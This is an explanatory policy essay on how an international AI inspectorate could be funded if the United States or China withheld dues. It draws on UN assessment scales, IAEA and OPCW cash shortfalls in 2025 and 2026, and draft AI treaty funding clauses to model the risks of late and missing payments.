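# How to fund an international AI inspectorate when the United States or China stops paying

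## How treaty bodies are funded, and what it means to withhold payment

An international AI inspectorate would be a treaty organization whose staff check whether governments and companies keep to agreed limits on developing advanced AI. No such organization exists. People who propose one usually start from two bodies that already inspect dangerous technologies: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

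Treaty bodies are funded largely by dues from their member states. The United States and China owe the most in the United Nations system, and they are also home to most frontier AI development. An AI inspectorate with ordinary treaty funding would therefore send its largest bills to the two governments it most needed to inspect. Either government could hurt the inspectorate by withholding payment, even if it stayed in the treaty and kept admitting inspectors to its data centers. The damage would depend on who sets the budget, what share each member owes, and when the money arrives.

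### From a budget to money in the bank

The UN General Assembly adopts a regular budget for each calendar year, nearly always by consensus. If it votes, each country has one vote and the budget needs two thirds of those present and voting. The Assembly divides the total among members using a scale of assessments, which it sets separately every three years according to each country's capacity to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2024) puts the 2024 budget at $3.6 billion and the United States' share at 22 percent, the maximum for any member, followed by China at 15.25 percent and Japan at 8.03 percent. Each member owes its percentage of the budget, so the United States owed roughly $790 million that year. China's share has since risen to about 20 percent. Some other UN agencies use the same scale, and some have their own formulas.

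The organization then bills its members, who have 30 days to pay. In 2026 only 55 states paid the regular budget in full within that time. By 30 September the number had reached 141, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026), meaning that 86 governments paid in full but late. A budget only authorizes spending, so the organization can hire people in January but must pay them from whatever cash has come in.

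Assessed contributions are dues that a state accepts a legal duty to pay when it joins an organization. Voluntary contributions carry no such duty, so a donor can stop them without owing anything. The mix varies a great deal between organizations. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024), Justin Curl, then a law student at Harvard, reports that voluntary money makes up more than 75 percent of the World Health Organization's budget and made up 95 percent of the International Organization for Migration's in 2024. He adds a third and usually smaller source, the money that organizations earn by selling publications or charging for services.

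Curl thinks an AI body should be able to carry out its core functions even if every voluntary contribution disappeared, because it will have to make decisions that upset its members, and some observers suspected the WHO of declaring the coronavirus emergency late for fear of losing Chinese money. That seems right, but replacing a voluntary contribution with an assessed one only obliges the donor to pay, and the donor still decides whether to send the money. In the United States, Congress generally approves the money for UN dues each year, and no treaty body can make it do so.

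### Five things that look like not paying

When an organization doesn't receive money it expected, officials and journalists tend to call this "unpaid dues". The phrase covers at least four situations, and people often also use it for a fifth, in which nobody owes anything.

Late payment is the mildest form of withholding. China paid the UN $641.4 million for the regular budget in September 2026, months after the 30-day deadline.

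A government may also be unable to pay. In 2011, during its debt crisis, Greece could not afford both its own research institutes and its membership fees at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN negotiated a new payment plan that temporarily suspended the fees, and Greece remained a member.

A state withholds payment when it could pay its dues but decides not to pay some or all of them. Two American laws forbid funding for UN bodies that give the Palestinians the standing of a member state. Under those laws, the United States withheld over $600 million in dues from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, between the 2012 fiscal year and 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service. It remained a member throughout, and its debt grew each year.

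The United States withdrew from UNESCO in 2018. A state that withdraws stops running up new dues but still owes the old ones. After the United States rejoined in 2023, the Biden administration asked Congress for $75 million in current dues and $25 million towards the arrears.

The last case is consent to a smaller budget. If the members agree to spend less, every state's bill shrinks in proportion and nobody is in arrears, but the organization still loses staff. The UN made large budget cuts in 2026, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. These cuts are a slightly imperfect example because Secretary-General António Guterres was warning that year of "imminent financial collapse" over unpaid contributions, and members have less freedom to refuse a cut when the money has already failed to arrive.

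A country's debt often combines late payment with deliberate withholding. The United States paid $725 million towards the UN regular budget in September 2026 and still owed more than $4 billion across the regular and peacekeeping budgets. Some of this debt arises because the American fiscal year does not match the UN's. Some of it is withholding. Congress caps the American share of peacekeeping at 25 percent, while the UN's assessment, as of 2024, was 26.94 percent, and the gap had by then produced over $1.1 billion in arrears. The State Department also pays certain dues a year behind. This looks like lateness today, but it began as a political decision, with President Reagan's withholdings in the 1980s, and nobody has since paid to reverse it.

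A remedy for one kind of nonpayment can be useless against another. Suspending a state's vote might move a government that is withholding payment, but it would only have humiliated Greece. From the outside, a late payer and a withholder look the same until the money arrives or the year ends.

### Exposure and liquidity

A body's exposure to a government is the share of its yearly income that the government can withhold. The UN regular budget's exposure to the United States is about 22 percent. The scale of assessments doesn't show the exposure of an organization like the WHO, because most of the organization's income comes from outside assessed contributions.

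How much a treaty body depends on its largest contributors varies with how it sets dues. The International Maritime Organization charges members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade. Curl likes this approach because the states that benefit most pay most, and he recommends something similar for AI, with a cap. Unless the cap were tight, dues based on computing power or the number of frontier developers would increase the inspectorate's dependence on the United States and China, because the two would owe an even larger share than under a scale based on national income.

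An organization is liquid if it has enough cash to pay its bills when they fall due, regardless of what its members owe it. Dues that arrive in September count in full towards the year's income, for example, but cannot cover the payroll in July. The UN came close to running out of cash in 2026. *ООН без взносов США и Китая в сентябре ждет кризис* (2026), a 1 July report by the Russian news agency РИА Новости, cites a UN official who expected a crisis in September unless the United States and China paid their dues, and expected the money to run out at the end of the year even if they did. In September the two governments paid about $1.37 billion between them.

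An organization with low exposure can therefore still run out of cash if enough members pay late at once. It can also run out of cash while members owe it large sums, because it cannot pay salaries with unpaid dues. When India raised the matter in October 2026, the UN was owed $1.46 billion in regular-budget dues, more than 90 percent of it by a single state.

### What an AI inspectorate would do

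Most of the inspectorate's work would concern chips. Large-scale AI development needs big clusters of physical hardware, which outsiders can detect, count and restrict far more easily than data or algorithms, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech form of inspection that could begin at once. International inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras so that no chips could be removed unnoticed.

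Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In one scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator keeps a register of every job its chips have run, and inspectors re-run a sample of those jobs in a data center that both sides trust. If the register proves accurate, there should not be enough unexplained chip time left for a forbidden training run. They think most of the techniques they survey need years of further research.

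*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) approaches AI inspection from arms control, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Multilateral treaties relied on an institution's own inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for bilateral treaties. Such institutions also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. The paper proposes a similar design for AI. A permanent network would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud traffic, and inspectors would visit sites when something looked unusual or when a top-tier facility was due for a visit. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to make an accusation.

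All of this is expensive to stop and restart. An interruption in funding could also do damage that a later payment would not repair, because a camera network is much less useful if its record has gaps.

### What it would cost

Curl gives the most direct estimate. He looked up the annual budgets of 20 international organizations, sorted the organizations into six groups by function, and used each group to suggest what an AI body with that function might cost.

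| Function | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million |
| Political coordination | $50 million to $500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million |
| Managing systemic risk and responding to crises | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Sharing benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion |

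An inspectorate belongs in the third row, where the IAEA is the usual comparison. The range spans a factor of ten, which makes it a weak forecast, and Curl calls existing budgets imperfect proxies. He also doubts that money is the main obstacle for a body of this type, since a country that can write its own export controls with a few allies has little reason to defer to an agency. Still, the range suggests that an inspectorate would cost much more than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, at about $10 million a year, and far less than the International Space Station, at $3 billion.

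Probably the nearest thing to a costing in the verification literature is an appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, and it counts inspections and chips, with no dollar budget. Suppose there are N chips in the world and a serious violation would take M of them. An inspector who picks one chip at random misses the guilty ones with probability 1 − M/N, and an inspector who picks n chips misses them every time with probability (1 − M/N)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 1 − p, where p is the chance of detection one wants, and solving for n gives

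n = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

where F is how many times a year the exercise has to happen. Baker assumes 2.5 billion chips, far above the number in existence at the time, and a violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year.

Baker estimates that the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items a year, which would make the AI workload between a third and three and a half times the nuclear one. The number of visits also looks manageable, since the IAEA makes about 2,900 inspections a year and there were an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide at the time of writing, only some of which held cutting-edge AI chips. Baker concludes that the direct costs would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar (less than ten times larger), but warns that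 the approximations are extremely rough.

Pay is one reason to think the dollar cost would run higher than the count of visits suggests. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A corps the size of the OPCW's, about 100 inspectors, would cost $8 million to $13 million a year at treaty-body salaries and $50 million to $300 million at industry salaries. An inspectorate would not need to match the top of the industry range for everyone, or perhaps for anyone, but even the bottom of that range would use up all of Curl's lower estimate.

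The other reason is equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues (2025) expect some agreements to require purpose-built verification hardware inside data centers and a mutually verified data center for running sensitive checks. Neither has an obvious counterpart in the budgets that Curl surveyed.

### Funding clauses in the draft treaties

The main existing draft of a treaty with an inspectorate is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that building artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to police the ban. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16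 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that the agency monitors. That threshold covers far more hardware than Baker's large data centers, though the draft also requires states to consolidate their chips into fewer sites if the agency asks.

Article III of the draft treaty covers funding in two sentences. All parties pay assessed contributions on a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling set by the agency's Executive Council. States may also make voluntary contributions, which go to safety research and to helping members build capacity. Inspections would therefore be funded only by assessed contributions, which meets Curl's test.

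The Executive Council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most things by majority. The United States and China would therefore have two of the 15 votes on how high the ceiling should be. The Council recommends a budget, and a conference of all parties, with one vote each, adopts it. American critics of the UN have complained for years that their country pays the largest share and has little influence over the budget, and they would have the same complaint about this arrangement. Article III contains no penalty for a party in arrears and creates no reserve.

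Another clause, in Article IV, makes this omission more serious than it looks. States must report medium-sized training runs to the agency in advance, and if the agency has not responded after 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend the deadline any number of times, but somebody has to read the report and send the notice. If the ISIA lost its reviewers because a large member had stopped paying, it would start approving these runs by default.

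Later in 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a revised version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drops the UN-derived scale, the floor and the ceiling. Only members of the Executive Council pay, on a scale the Council sets, and the Council initially consists of the United States and China. Article III again has no clause on arrears or reserves.

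This design is about as exposed to non-payment as one can be. The two states that most need inspecting would supply the whole regular budget, and if they split it equally, either could stop half of it by not paying. The Council adopts the budget by consensus, so one member could also block funding without withholding anything it owes, by refusing to agree to a budget at all. The article has no fallback for a year in which that happens.

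There is still a case for this arrangement. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to reflect where power over AI lies, and they expect the two governments to verify each other directly, with their own inspectors and intelligence services working alongside a central technical body. If that body ran out of money, some of the checking would presumably continue at national expense. Medium-sized training runs also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, so a run may not legally begin without them. This rule protects against a quiet lapse in funding, but it offers less protection against a government that has decided to stop cooperating, because that government's inspectors are half of the system.

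### The model inspectorate

Funding arrangements are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical body. The model inspectorate spends $400 million a year, towards the upper end of Curl's range. This figure assumes that expensive staff and new equipment would push costs up. Members' shares of the budget follow the UN scale of assessments, with China's rounded to 20 percent.

| Payer | Share | Dues per year |
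|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 percent | $88 million |
| China | 20 percent | $80 million |
| Both together | 42 percent | $168 million |
| All other members | 58 percent | $232 million |

The figures are illustrative. Nobody has drawn up a budget for such a body, and a real negotiation could end somewhere quite different.

Even in this simple version, annual totals make it easy to miss how early the inspectorate would run out of cash. Assume it spends evenly, about $33 million a month, has no reserve, and receives every other member's payment in January, which is optimistic given the UN's record. If the United States alone pays nothing, the cash lasts until the second week of October. If China alone pays nothing, it lasts about a week longer. If neither pays, the $232 million from everyone else runs out before the end of July.

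Now suppose both governments intend to pay in full, and do so at the end of September, roughly as they paid the UN in 2026. The inspectorate receives its full $400 million over the year, but it runs out of money in late July and is $68 million behind on its bills by the time the payments arrive. If the members instead agreed to a smaller budget of $360 million, Washington would owe $79.2 million and Beijing $72 million. The inspectorate would have $40 million less to spend, but there would be no arrears.

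## Late and missing payments to weapons inspectorates in 2025 and 2026

Two weapons inspectorates ran short of cash in 2025 and 2026. Both get their largest contributions from the United States and China, the governments that would matter most to an AI inspectorate. The IAEA warned in June 2026 that it could cover its operations only until mid-August. In November the OPCW announced that it would pause operational work for December.

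### What Washington and Beijing owe the IAEA

The IAEA bases its members' dues on the UN scale but relies more on US payments. Its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) raises the share of the largest payer, the United States, from 22 percent to 25 percent and multiplies nearly every other member's UN percentage by about 0.962 to keep the total at 100. China's share falls from 20 percent to roughly 19.2 percent, so the two countries together owe about 44 percent. Final bills differ slightly from these rates because some members get partial relief on inspection costs and 32 others make up the difference.

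It is hard to learn from the press how much money this is. In The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA directors general, and John Carlson, a fellow of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, write that the United States and China account for 45 percent of the agency's annual budget, "roughly $250 million". That figure could be either the whole budget or the two states' share of it. A summary printed with the article gives it as the whole budget.

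The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2026 budget is €377.9 million plus $61.1 million, or about $475 million at $1.10 to the euro. The United States and China together owe 45 percent of that, or about $215 million. An estimate of $250 million for their combined share is therefore rather high, and even that is only about half of what the agency spends. Nuclear verification, the part of the agency closest to an AI inspectorate, takes about two fifths of the budget.

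Members must pay by 1 January or within 30 days of receiving the bill, whichever is later. The agency also asks them to tell it by 1 January when they intend to pay, so that it can forecast its cash flow.

### How the IAEA ran short

The payment problems developed quickly. The IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025) describes a fairly ordinary year, in which the agency collected 97 percent of its dues. At the end of the year, members owed €48.8 million, including debts from earlier years. Venezuela alone owed €21.3 million of this. The United States owed the regular budget only €204,382, compared with its yearly bill of around €100 million.

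In November 2025, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that late dues had caused a serious liquidity problem. In reply, the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (EEAS, 2025), published by the EU's diplomatic service, said every EU member had already paid in full. The IAEA's accounts for 2025 later showed €124.2 million outstanding, nearly a third of that year's dues. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (EEAS, 2026) called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented.

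The EU didn't say which members owed money, and the total isn't enough to identify them. If the United States had paid nothing in 2025 and all older debts had remained unpaid, members would have owed about €150 million. The United States may have paid part of its bill, or it may have paid nothing while other members cleared old debts. China may also have owed some of the money. Tilemann and Carlson say only that both governments have increasingly failed to pay on time.

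Despite late and missing payments, the IAEA spent 99.8 percent of its regular budget in 2025, a higher proportion than in 2024, presumably by running down cash it already held. It can't do this for long. It had €931.4 million in cash and investments at the end of 2024, but that figure covers all its funds, including voluntary money that donors gave for particular projects.

In June 2026 Grossi gave the Board the mid-August date. More than half of the members had not yet paid for the year, including those with the largest bills, according to EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Tilemann and Carlson report that Grossi also warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. Those obligations include salaries and rent, as well as the inspections it must carry out under agreements with some 180 countries.

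There is little evidence that the shortage had reached the inspectors by then. The one saving that the EU statement describes, on staff benefits, was a response to a budget frozen in cash terms, not to late dues. The agency's budget separates verification from its other work to calculate each member's bill, but this does not give inspections first claim on incoming cash. In 2024 the verification programme spent 99.2 percent of its money, a higher share than any of the agency's other five programmes.

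War in Iran caused the large gap in inspections in 2026, and more money would not have got inspectors into the bombed sites. In Grossi's June statement, the IAEA (2026) reported that it had stopped all field verification there in February because of the war and had only just resumed it, at a single power plant. It had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for almost a year.

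The IAEA kept operating past mid-August and opened its annual conference in Vienna on 14 September, with around 4,000 people expected. Grossi's speech there was upbeat, judging by Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026), but Tilemann and Carlson, writing the same month, still called the crisis ongoing. Neither account explains whether a large payment arrived in time or the agency put off its bills.

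Grossi had given a similar warning during an earlier shortage. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reports him saying that 44 percent of members were in arrears and that he would soon be unable to pay for salaries or lighting. The agency survived that shortage too. Readers could reasonably discount his predicted dates somewhat, since an agency head has good reason to choose alarming ones. The €124.2 million that members owed is harder to discount, because it was two and a half times what they owed a year earlier.

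### The OPCW's missing quarter

The OPCW is much smaller, and its funding shortage did more visible damage. Its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in The Hague on 23 November 2026 that a quarter of the year's budget had not arrived. Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*, a Japanese report, gives the budget as €83 million, or about $91 million.

Dallafior had written to staff three days earlier that the largest payer, which she didn't name but is the United States, had not paid in full. The American bill for 2026 was €17 million, and the United States had paid 20 percent of it by October, according to numbers that Greg Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons, gave Reuters. The Times of Israel ran the Reuters report as *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

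That leaves €13.6 million unpaid by the United States. The OPCW's total shortfall was a quarter of its budget, or nearly €21 million. If the United States paid nothing more before Dallafior spoke, it accounted for about two thirds of the shortfall and other members for the rest.

An earlier account, ПРАЙМ's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), made the American debt look far larger. This Russian agency's summary of a Washington Post report states that the United States paid a fifth of "approximately $90 million" and withheld tens of millions. The $90 million is the whole OPCW budget. The American bill was about $19 million, of which about $15 million went unpaid. The IAEA's $250 million figure involves the same confusion. The difference matters here because $15 million, a trivial sum for the American government, was still enough to disrupt the OPCW.

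The OPCW used up an €8 million reserve before making its announcement. Dallafior said the organisation would stop operational activities in December to take stock and revise its plans for 2027. The pause would cover some work partly funded by voluntary contributions, including deployments to Syria.

A pause could do the most harm in Syria. Since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, OPCW inspectors and the new Syrian authorities have found large quantities of lethal chemical weapons that his government never declared, and they are preparing to destroy them. Voluntary contributions alone don't sustain this work, because the deployments also rely on an organization funded by dues. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem if a donor bought its cameras but nobody paid the staff who watch them.

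American officials appear to see some value in these agencies. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026), a brief for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, refers to two nonproliferation agencies that the State Department had identified as directly advancing American security and economic interests. The brief came out a week after the Washington Post's report on the OPCW, which is probably its source for one of the two. The other is most likely the IAEA, although the description would also fit the nuclear test-ban organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. The other two cases don't show whether the CTBTO was also short of money.

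### How the two governments pay

China pays its UN dues late but in full. It finished paying its 2025 dues on 29 October 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). In July 2026 it still owed about $430 million for that year's regular budget, and the UN's controller said it usually pays in instalments, according to Bloomberg's *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments*. Dunyo's *UN Warns of Possible Funding Shortfall in September* reports that the UN expected the rest in September and December.

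The United States has been far less predictable. It paid the UN nothing in 2025 and $160 million in February 2026 (Amiri and Lee, 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*), before the larger payment that September. A UN official told The National (2026) in January that the United States accounted for about 95 percent of what members owed, and that China had consistently paid its full share. The official considered non-payment far more dangerous than late payment. Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) also distinguishes the two, attributing most of the UN's difficulties to American withholding and Chinese lateness.

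The distinction between late and missing payments matters over several years, but less within a single year. Suppose the United States pays the model inspectorate as it paid the OPCW and China pays it as it paid the UN in 2025. The United States pays $17.6 million, a fifth of the $88 million it owes, and China pays its full $80 million at the end of October. Everyone else pays the full $232 million in January. Assume, generously, that the American money arrives in January too.

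The inspectorate then starts the year with $249.6 million and spends it by the middle of August. When China's $80 million arrives with two months left in the year, total income reaches $329.6 million, but the year's bills have already reached $333.3 million. China has paid in full, yet the inspectorate is still almost $4 million behind and has no more income coming. It ends the year $70.4 million short, all of it money the United States did not pay. Without the American shortfall, the Chinese payment would have arrived less than two weeks after the cash ran out, and the inspectorate would have ended the year with its bills paid.

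### Why they hold back money

In April 2026 the United States told the UN it would not pay the billions it owed unless the organization cut costs and made changes to counter Chinese influence, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"*. China's mission replied that unpaid American dues were the root cause of the UN's financial trouble, and its delegate told the UN's budget committee that payments "must not be made with strings attached", according to the UN's summary of the meeting.

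The evidence is thinner for the OPCW. The State Department told the Washington Post that it continually assesses whether the organization can manage American taxpayers' money responsibly, and that it supports the mission and wants the budget to go as far as possible, according to ПРАЙМ. On 24 November a spokesperson repeated the point about efficiency and declined to discuss specific payments. This sounds like a milder form of the UN policy, but the department named no reform that would release the money. The term "withholding" came from the Post's unnamed sources.

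The American budget calendar explains at most part of the delay, because the United States had the same calendar in 2024 and finished that year owing the IAEA almost nothing.

Neither government seems to have tied its late IAEA dues to anything the agency did. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States joined France, Germany and Britain in declaring "full support" for the agency's work. The statement was made to the same June meeting that heard Grossi's warning about cash. If Tilemann and Carlson are right that Washington was paying late, it was late in paying an inspectorate whose work on Iran it publicly backed. An AI inspectorate could therefore go unpaid even if Washington was satisfied with its work.

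At that meeting, China joined Iran and Russia in calling Grossi's reporting on the Security Council's Iran resolutions "politically driven", in a text published by Iran Watch (2026). This complaint probably does not explain China's late dues, because it concerned the legal status of those resolutions, and China also pays the UN late, where it has no such dispute over Iran inspections.

Others have judged the delays more harshly, with Tilemann and Carlson calling those by both governments "bullying behaviour" that could distort the IAEA's priorities. According to Gazeta.ru's *СМИ узнали о риске разорения ООН к концу лета* (2026), Jordie Hannum told the Wall Street Journal that China had been manipulating the payment system for several years. Hannum runs the Better World Campaign, which lobbies for American funding of the UN. These critics may be right, since a government can put pressure on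 an organization by paying late and lose very little itself. But they are inferring motive from the pattern of payments, and a slow bureaucracy that faces no penalty for lateness would produce much the same pattern.

None of these disputes involved an inspection that either government had strong reasons to fear. IAEA safeguards mainly concern other countries, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States and China keep their nuclear weapons. The OPCW inspects chemical plants in both countries, but the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, and neither government's position in the world depends on what inspectors find at these plants. Frontier AI could be far more important to both governments than the sites these agencies inspect in their countries.

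Higher stakes could make a government either more or less likely to pay. A government that wanted to hide a training run would gain a great deal if the inspectorate couldn't afford to visit, and $88 million would be a small sum to withhold for that purpose. But it would also lose inspections of the other side's data centers, and those might be worth more to it than the money. The United States takes no comparable risk when it underpays the OPCW, because the inspections most likely to stop are in Syria.

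## Ceilings on one state's share of the budget

The simplest way to reduce an organization's exposure to one government is to charge that government less. The UN does this by capping any member's share of its budget at 22 percent, a rate only the United States pays. With a lower cap, an AI inspectorate would lose less if Washington or Beijing stopped paying. But other members would have to make up the difference, and they would need a reason to agree.

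### How the UN works out each member's share

The UN uses a fixed method to turn capacity to pay into percentage shares of the budget. The General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), the resolution that set the rates for 2025 to 2027, lists the elements of the calculation. The *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024), by the expert committee that prepares the scale, explains the arithmetic.

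The UN scale of assessments starts from gross national income, roughly what a country's residents and companies earn in a year. UN statisticians convert each member's income into dollars and average it over three years and over six (2020–2022 and 2017–2022 for the current scale). They use each average to calculate every member's share of world income, take both sets of shares through the later steps, and average the results at the end.

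Countries below the World Bank's high-income line then have an eighth of their foreign debt deducted from their income each year, on the assumption that they repay the debt over eight years. This moves less than one percentage point of the whole scale between countries.

The discount for low income moves about ten times as much. It goes to countries whose income per person is below the world average, which was $11,897 in the three-year calculation and $11,473 in the six-year one. A country's share falls by 80 percent of the percentage gap between its income per person and the average. If the average were $5,000, a country with an income of $1,000 per person would be 80 percent below it, so its share would fall by 80 percent of 80 percent, or 64 percent. Countries above the average, except the one at the ceiling, make up the difference in proportion to their income.

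The last step applies three limits. Every member pays at least 0.001 percent of the budget, the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 percent each, and no member pays more than 22 percent. The other members cover the amount that the 22 percent ceiling removes from the American bill, in proportion to their own rates. Members already held at one of the two lower limits are exempt from this increase.

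| Country | Share of world income (%) | After debt and low-income adjustments (%) | Final rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 25.283 | 22.000 |
| China | 18.448 | 19.319 | 20.004 |
| Japan | 5.500 | 6.595 | 6.930 |
| Germany | 4.521 | 5.416 | 5.692 |
| India | 3.153 | 1.052 | 1.106 |
| Bangladesh | 0.460 | 0.169 | 0.010 |

The ceiling lowers the American rate by 3.283 percentage points. In the model inspectorate, that would save the United States about $13 million a year, of which China would pay about $2.5 million. The total saving is larger because the United States also avoids paying its share of the low-income discount, which would add roughly another three points to its rate.

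The effect of a fixed ceiling depends on the capped country's share of world income. The 22 percent ceiling cut the American share of the budget by 8.467 percentage points in the 2007–2009 scale, but by only 0.762 points in the 2016–2018 scale, after the American share of world income had fallen. The reduction has grown again since then.

### How China reached 20 percent

China paid less than 1 percent of the regular budget in the late 1990s. Its rate was 15.254 percent in the 2022–2024 scale and is 20.004 percent in the current one. Economic growth explains only part of this latest rise of nearly a third. China's share of world income rose by about a tenth between the two scales. If its rate had risen in the same proportion, it would now pay about 16.9 percent.

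Most of the other three points came from the low-income discount. China used to be below the threshold in both calculations. In the current scale it moved above the threshold in the three-year calculation, where it lost its discount and began paying towards other countries' discounts. The margin was very small. The United Nations report puts China's income per person at $11,683 and the world average at $11,685.

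China's final rate of 20.004 percent is below the 22 percent ceiling, but the ceiling may still have lowered it. The Committee on Contributions says that only one country has benefited from the ceiling. In the last step of the Committee's table, the other members take on the share that the ceiling removes from the American bill. The rates of Japan, Germany and India all rise by about 4.8 percent in that step, but China's rises by only 3.3 percent. The most likely explanation is that China's three-year result was above 22 percent and the ceiling cut it to 22. Averaging that with a six-year result of about 18 percent would give 20.004. This is an inference, because the table shows only the averages, but it fits the numbers closely.

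If it is right, China's share currently differs by about four percentage points, or $16 million a year in the model inspectorate, depending on whether China is slightly above or slightly below average income. If an inspectorate copied the UN scale, a movement in the exchange rate could change its exposure to China by that much. A ceiling would at least limit the change.

These swings also affect other organizations. Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reports that the new UN scale raised China's dues to the World Health Organization while China was resisting a further increase planned for all members.

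Bodies that adapt the UN scale for their own budgets also have to raise other members' rates when the largest payer is missing. The United States, which pays 22 percent on the UN scale, never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. Spreading that share among the other members would raise China's rate to about 25.6 percent, but the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) applies its own ceiling of 22 percent, which should hold China's rate down. If the United States withdrew from the model inspectorate, China's dues would rise from $80 million to about $103 million without a ceiling, or to $88 million with a 22 percent ceiling.

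The UN could change its method before the next scale, which covers 2028 to 2030. The General Assembly has asked the Committee for recommendations by the main part of the Assembly's 82nd session, in late 2027. In June 2025 the Committee carried every element of the method over to the following year, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page, and agreed to keep studying how far any reform should go. Its next session was due to run from 1 to 19 June 2026. In August the UN still listed the Committee's 2025 report as the latest.

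### Why the American share fell from 40 percent to 22

The UN has had a ceiling since its first scale of assessments, in 1946, when the United States paid 39.89 percent of the budget. Based on income alone, its share would have been nearly half, because the war had wrecked so many other economies. The United States wanted to pay no more than 25 percent. *Time for a New Helms–Biden Agreement to Reform the U.N.* (Schaefer 2022), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives two reasons for the American objection: other members should contribute meaningfully, and no single member should gain excessive influence by paying so much.

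The General Assembly accepted part of this argument in 1948, when it agreed that no member should pay more than a third of the budget in normal times. As other economies recovered, the ceiling fell in steps to 33.33 percent in 1954. In 1957 the Assembly set a target of 30 percent, which it planned to reach by using the dues of newly admitted members. The rate was still 31.52 percent in the early 1970s.

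The next cut was much larger. In 1972 Congress passed a law against paying more than 25 percent, and the Assembly agreed to a 25 percent ceiling that December. East and West Germany joined the UN the following year, and their dues covered much of the gap. The ceiling stayed at 25 percent until 2001, when it fell to 22 percent because Congress had made this a condition of paying off American arrears. Other governments had already planned their budgets for that year, so the media owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the difference.

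American pressure was behind most of these cuts, but they were easier to make when another country had money to contribute. An AI inspectorate could not count on a new member the size of West Germany joining later. But if the founding members agreed on a low ceiling before the first bills went out, nobody's bill would have to rise. That is a reason to write a number into the treaty instead of leaving it to a council, as the draft by Yudkowsky and Soares does.

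A ceiling that the payer sets without the other members' agreement adds to the arrears and leaves the budget just as dependent on that payer, as happened with UN peacekeeping. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge on top of their ordinary rates to cover discounts for poorer countries. Congress passed a 25 percent cap on American payments in 1994, but the UN never adopted it. According to Schaefer, the American rate dropped below 26 percent in 2008 and 2009, then climbed to 28.57 percent in 2016. It was still about 26 percent in 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*.

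### What a 10 percent ceiling would do

In 1985 Olof Palme, then prime minister of Sweden, called for a much lower ceiling, usually given in later accounts as 10 percent. He argued that an organization belonging to all its members should not depend so heavily on one of them. The Reagan administration reportedly rejected the idea because a smaller share would reduce American influence. Forty years earlier, American officials had asked for a lower share partly so that no country would have that kind of influence.

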